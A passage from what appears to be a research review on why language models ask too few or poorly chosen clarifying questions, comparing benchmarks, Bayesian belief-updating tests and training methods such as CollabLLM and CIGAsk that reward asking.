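|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing uncertainty | Computer tasks without a goal (AM-Bench) | Success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, and agents seldom asked | Telling agents to ask first (SWE-Clar): GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 6% to 49% |
| Holding the right hypotheses | Twenty Questions without a filter (BED-LLM) | GPT-4o found 25% of the animals | Checking each hypothesis against each answer: 93% |
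| Proposing questions | Objects with no list (GuessingGame) | LLaMA-3.3 70B asked mostly yes/no questions and found 39% | Requiring open questions: 97% |
| Picking the best one | Ready-made questions (BED-LLM) | GPT-4o found 70% of the animals when it picked | Calculating the expected information gain (EIG): 93% |
| Using the answer | Finished Twenty Questions games | DeepSeek-V3.2 named 58% of the items | Giving the same games to its reasoning version: 95% |
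| Stopping | Logic problems with three missing facts | Qwen3-30B Thinking gathered enough facts in 27.5% | Requiring at least three questions: 53% |

*One case for each step. The remedy for the first step comes from a different test with different tasks.*

The row on finished games isolates its step well, because both versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 saw the same questions and answers. The rows on removing BED-LLM's filter and requiring open questions do so less well, because each intervention changed more than one thing.

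### Why the scores do not line up

Choosing better questions clearly helped Llama-4-Scout in Guess Who? but barely changed its score in Battleship.

This is expected if a player must get several steps right to succeed. Suppose a player wins only if it asks good enough questions and then uses the answers correctly, and the two are independent. If it uses answers correctly 20% of the time, raising its chance of asking good enough questions from 50% to 100% adds 10 percentage points to its win rate. If it uses answers correctly 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 45 points. The benefit of fixing one step depends on the player's other weaknesses, so the remedies in the table cannot be ranked by the points they add.

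Models also ask too little in some cases and too much in others. In the logic problems, Gemini-3-Flash usually stopped asking questions too early and GPT-5 too late, but GPT-5 often stopped too early in the gene regulation problems. Coding agents often guess when they should ask, but GPT-6 Astra's errors in choosing flats and scheduling meetings were mostly unnecessary questions. That test listed asking as an option, which the coding tasks often did not.

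Results would not be comparable even if every study measured them in bits. People playing Battleship averaged 0.35 bits per question, and so did the untrained Llama 2 when Mazzaccara and colleagues had it identify one of eight celebrities. But the maximum per question was 0.53 bits in Battleship and 1 bit in the celebrity game, so people came much closer to their maximum.

Success rates are hard to compare across tests because blind guessing succeeds far more often in some than in others, and answerers differ in how much help they give. The safest comparisons are between two conditions of the same experiment.

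### Does training reward answering at once?

Chat models learn partly from annotators, who read a conversation and rank several possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this process teaches models to answer when they should ask. An annotator who sees only the next reply cannot tell where a clarifying question would lead, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much.

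They instead judge a reply after one more exchange. Suppose half the people who type a question mean one thing and half mean another. A direct answer can satisfy only half of them. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it looks worse at first, but it can lead to the right answer for everyone. In the experiment, a simulated user responded to each clarifying question once for every accepted answer, and the model then gave its final answers. The question's score was the share of these answers that were right. A direct answer won any tie, which discourages needless questions.

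Zhang and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, on factual questions that people typed into Google. They scored the models' answers by F1, which measures overlap with the accepted answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained on the outcome of the extra exchange scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained with a reward model that learned from rankings of single replies.

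However, every model in this comparison asked a question every time. The result therefore shows that later turns are a better guide to *which* question to ask, but not that ranking single replies makes models reluctant to ask. The new method also had an advantage because its labels came from accepted answers to the same kind of factual question as the test, while the reward model was general-purpose.

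Training that looked one exchange ahead taught Llama 2 little about when to ask. When the model could choose between asking and answering, this training raised its F1 from 21.3 to 24.3, and it asked 56% of the time. Asking just as often but at random would have scored 23.4. The model's decisions matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

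The simulated user may also have been too helpful. On questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a question first, although there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user had access to the right answer. The researchers discarded responses that contained it, but the remaining responses could still have given strong hints.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and averages a reward over the continuations. The reward combines task success, a length penalty and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

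In one of their examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't request. Another is a question about the user's preferences, to be answered before any code is written. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. A reward based only on whether the current reply solves the task gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward also includes the following turns, the question scores much higher.

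Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards. On a document-writing task, rewards that included future turns produced better documents and shorter conversations than a reward based only on the current turn. This is good evidence that looking ahead helps, because the rewards otherwise measured the same things.

A version trained on programming help also asked for clarification more often in an unfamiliar task, answering questions about short texts. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model got better at recognising ambiguity, but it also asked many more needless questions.

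In a study with 201 people, those who wrote a document with the trained model spent 10.4% less time and were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original. Prompting the original model to ask questions made the work take about 6% longer than using it without that prompt. A general instruction to ask more questions may therefore waste people's time, even though good questions can save it.

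Both studies support training on later turns as a remedy. Testing the suspected cause would require measuring how often the same model asks questions before and after ordinary preference training.

### Do beliefs change as probability theory requires?

Another possible explanation is that models do not update their beliefs properly. A consistent questioner's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have after the next answer, which statisticians call the martingale property. For example, the dog has a probability of 12.5% before the question "Is it a mammal?". That probability rises to 25% after a "yes" and falls to zero after a "no", which averages 12.5%.

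EIG depends on the model's beliefs being consistent. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the animal is a dog but would be only 60% sure after either answer. Its uncertainty would rise from 0.47 to 0.97 bits whatever the answer, so the question would have an expected gain of −0.50 bits. Expected gain can't be negative when beliefs are consistent. The two forms of the EIG formula can also give different results for such a model, and BED-LLM did much worse with one than with the other.

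Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for violations of Bayesian inference in models up to GPT-4. In one test, they gave a model 50 results from a simulated biased coin and let it continue the series many times. The model learns nothing new from results it makes up itself, so its prediction, averaged over the continuations, should stay the same as the series grows.

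Over 25 made-up results, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact calculation, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on simple patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

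Later work by Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepts that the violations exist but disputes how much they matter. It measures the extra surprise per prediction, in bits, compared with an exact Bayesian calculation. After 256 coin-like results, the excess was only 0.02 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Conversations provide far fewer than 256 examples, and the penalty can be higher with less data. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs, the penalty was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. With groups of three numbers, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32. Twenty Questions ends before 25 answers, so the small penalty after 256 examples is not very reassuring about a model that asks questions.

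In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026, *From Drift to Coherence*) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independent answers of its own at the start greatly reduced the drift, and so did further training. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for consistency but does not prove it.

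None of these tests involves learning from someone else's answers, which a questioner has to do. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns the martingale property into a measure of how far a model's existing opinion predicts the direction of its next change of mind. This can detect a model whose opinions harden regardless of the evidence, but a model that ignored every answer and never changed its mind would satisfy the property perfectly and score zero, the best possible result.

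Models failed differently in Twenty Questions, where they proposed hypotheses that contradicted answers they had already received. The repeat of BED-LLM with 2026 models tested this more directly by comparing a model's belief with an exact update after each real answer.

### Is asking a skill that models have not practised?

If models ask poor questions because they lack practice, training should help, and the improvement should carry over to new tasks. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested this with Llama 2-Chat 7B. For each of 10,000 games with eight candidates, they had the model propose questions until one divided the candidates exactly in half. They paired these questions with proposals expected to yield less than 0.8 bits of information, then trained the model on 55,000 pairs to prefer the even split.

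The threshold for counting a question as bad determined what the model could learn. The training games went from eight candidates to four and then two. With eight candidates, a question that separates two from the other six is worth 0.81 bits, just above the threshold. With four, a question that singles out one is also worth 0.81 bits. The bad examples were therefore redundant questions and, at the start of a game, questions that single out one of the eight candidates.

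Training raised the success rate from 57% to 69% on new items from familiar categories and from 51% to 61% on unfamiliar kinds of objects. The success rate for celebrities hardly changed, but winning games took 5.1 questions instead of 7.6. The trained model also used answers better. After a "no", it asked about the remaining category, while the original model tended to ask a weak second question.

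In a set of 29 varied candidates, success rose from 17% to 31% (5 to 9 wins in 29 games), while the average information gain of the questions fell slightly. With so few games, the increase in wins may be due to chance.

The form of training mattered. Training the model to imitate good questions, without showing it which ones to avoid, was evidently not enough, because its success rate fell by 9 to 24 percentage points on all three sets of eight candidates.

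PAPRIKA, a 2025 method by Tajwar and colleagues, trains models on a range of word games to make them more generally curious. Pedrozo and colleagues compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way with the original on Guess My City and found little difference, so there is no clear evidence that the training transfers. They tested this on only one game, though, and the original model already won every time when it could see the list of cities.

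More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In the Twenty Questions experiments with Gemma-4-E4B, rewarding questions for their EIG improved play even in some categories the model had not practised. *RPS* (2026) rewards the model for how much closer each exchange brings its estimate of a user's hidden information to the truth.

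Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the timing and the content of a question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains Qwen2.5-7B on questions about tables in financial reports. A user might ask for a company's tax losses without saying which year. The reward for content compares how likely a fixed copy of the model finds the right answer with and without the user's reply:

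gain = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log2 4, or 2 bits. The actual reward uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. The gain depends on the reply the model actually gets, so a single score partly reflects luck, but luck should largely average out over thousands of examples. A second reward, for timing, adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one.

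| Rewards in training | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | F1 of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Final answer and content | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Final answer and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

*Results from Li and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B, with one training run per row. F1 here measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.*

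Rewarding only the final answer hardly taught the model to ask questions, although asking would often have improved that answer. The model never asked questions at the start of reinforcement learning, and training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. For the same reason, fixing short-sighted rewards by delaying them until the end of the conversation helps little if the model never asks.

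The fully trained model still asked many needless clarifying questions. About 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification were about questions that were already clear.

The researchers say CIGAsk transfers to two other collections of questions, but they retrained the model on each one. They also ran the model trained on financial tables on two general-knowledge tests, to check that it had not started asking too many questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in the first test and 9.4% in the second, NQ Open. NQ Open's questions come from Google searches, and Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of them ambiguous, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguity there.

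### How the explanations fare with newer models

Many later reasoning models ask good questions, which makes them a good test of all three explanations. In the repeat of BED-LLM, the 2026 models updated their beliefs far more consistently with reasoning than without it. The martingale tests also measured predictions made without reasoning. Poor updating therefore looks more like a limit on what language models can do without reasoning first than a fixed property of the models.

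The same comparison counts against the idea that models simply lack practice. Each model had the same training in both conditions, so much of the skill was already there and the models needed room to use it. GPT-5 also asked very informative questions in Battleship without outside calculation. These results do not prove that practice is unnecessary, because companies do not publish everything they train their models on. Practice seems to matter more for small models such as Gemma-4-E4B, which improved with training but not with reasoning.

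A habit of answering immediately fits the remaining failures better than an inability to think of good questions. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models failed mostly by not asking. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna did far better when the instructions told it to ask first, and it would not have improved so much if it had lacked good questions to ask.

But developers can easily change much of this behaviour through instructions, whatever training contributes to it. More explicit wording removed most of GPT-6 Astra's errors about when to ask, and in AM-Bench the software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. However, CollabLLM's user study shows that a crude instruction can make things worse.

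None of the three explanations accounts well for the failures in simulated laboratories, where models struggled to predict what each hypothesis implies for an unfamiliar system. A simulator can supply those predictions, but only if the model knows enough about the system to build one. Practice at Twenty Questions or a greater willingness to ask questions would not supply them.
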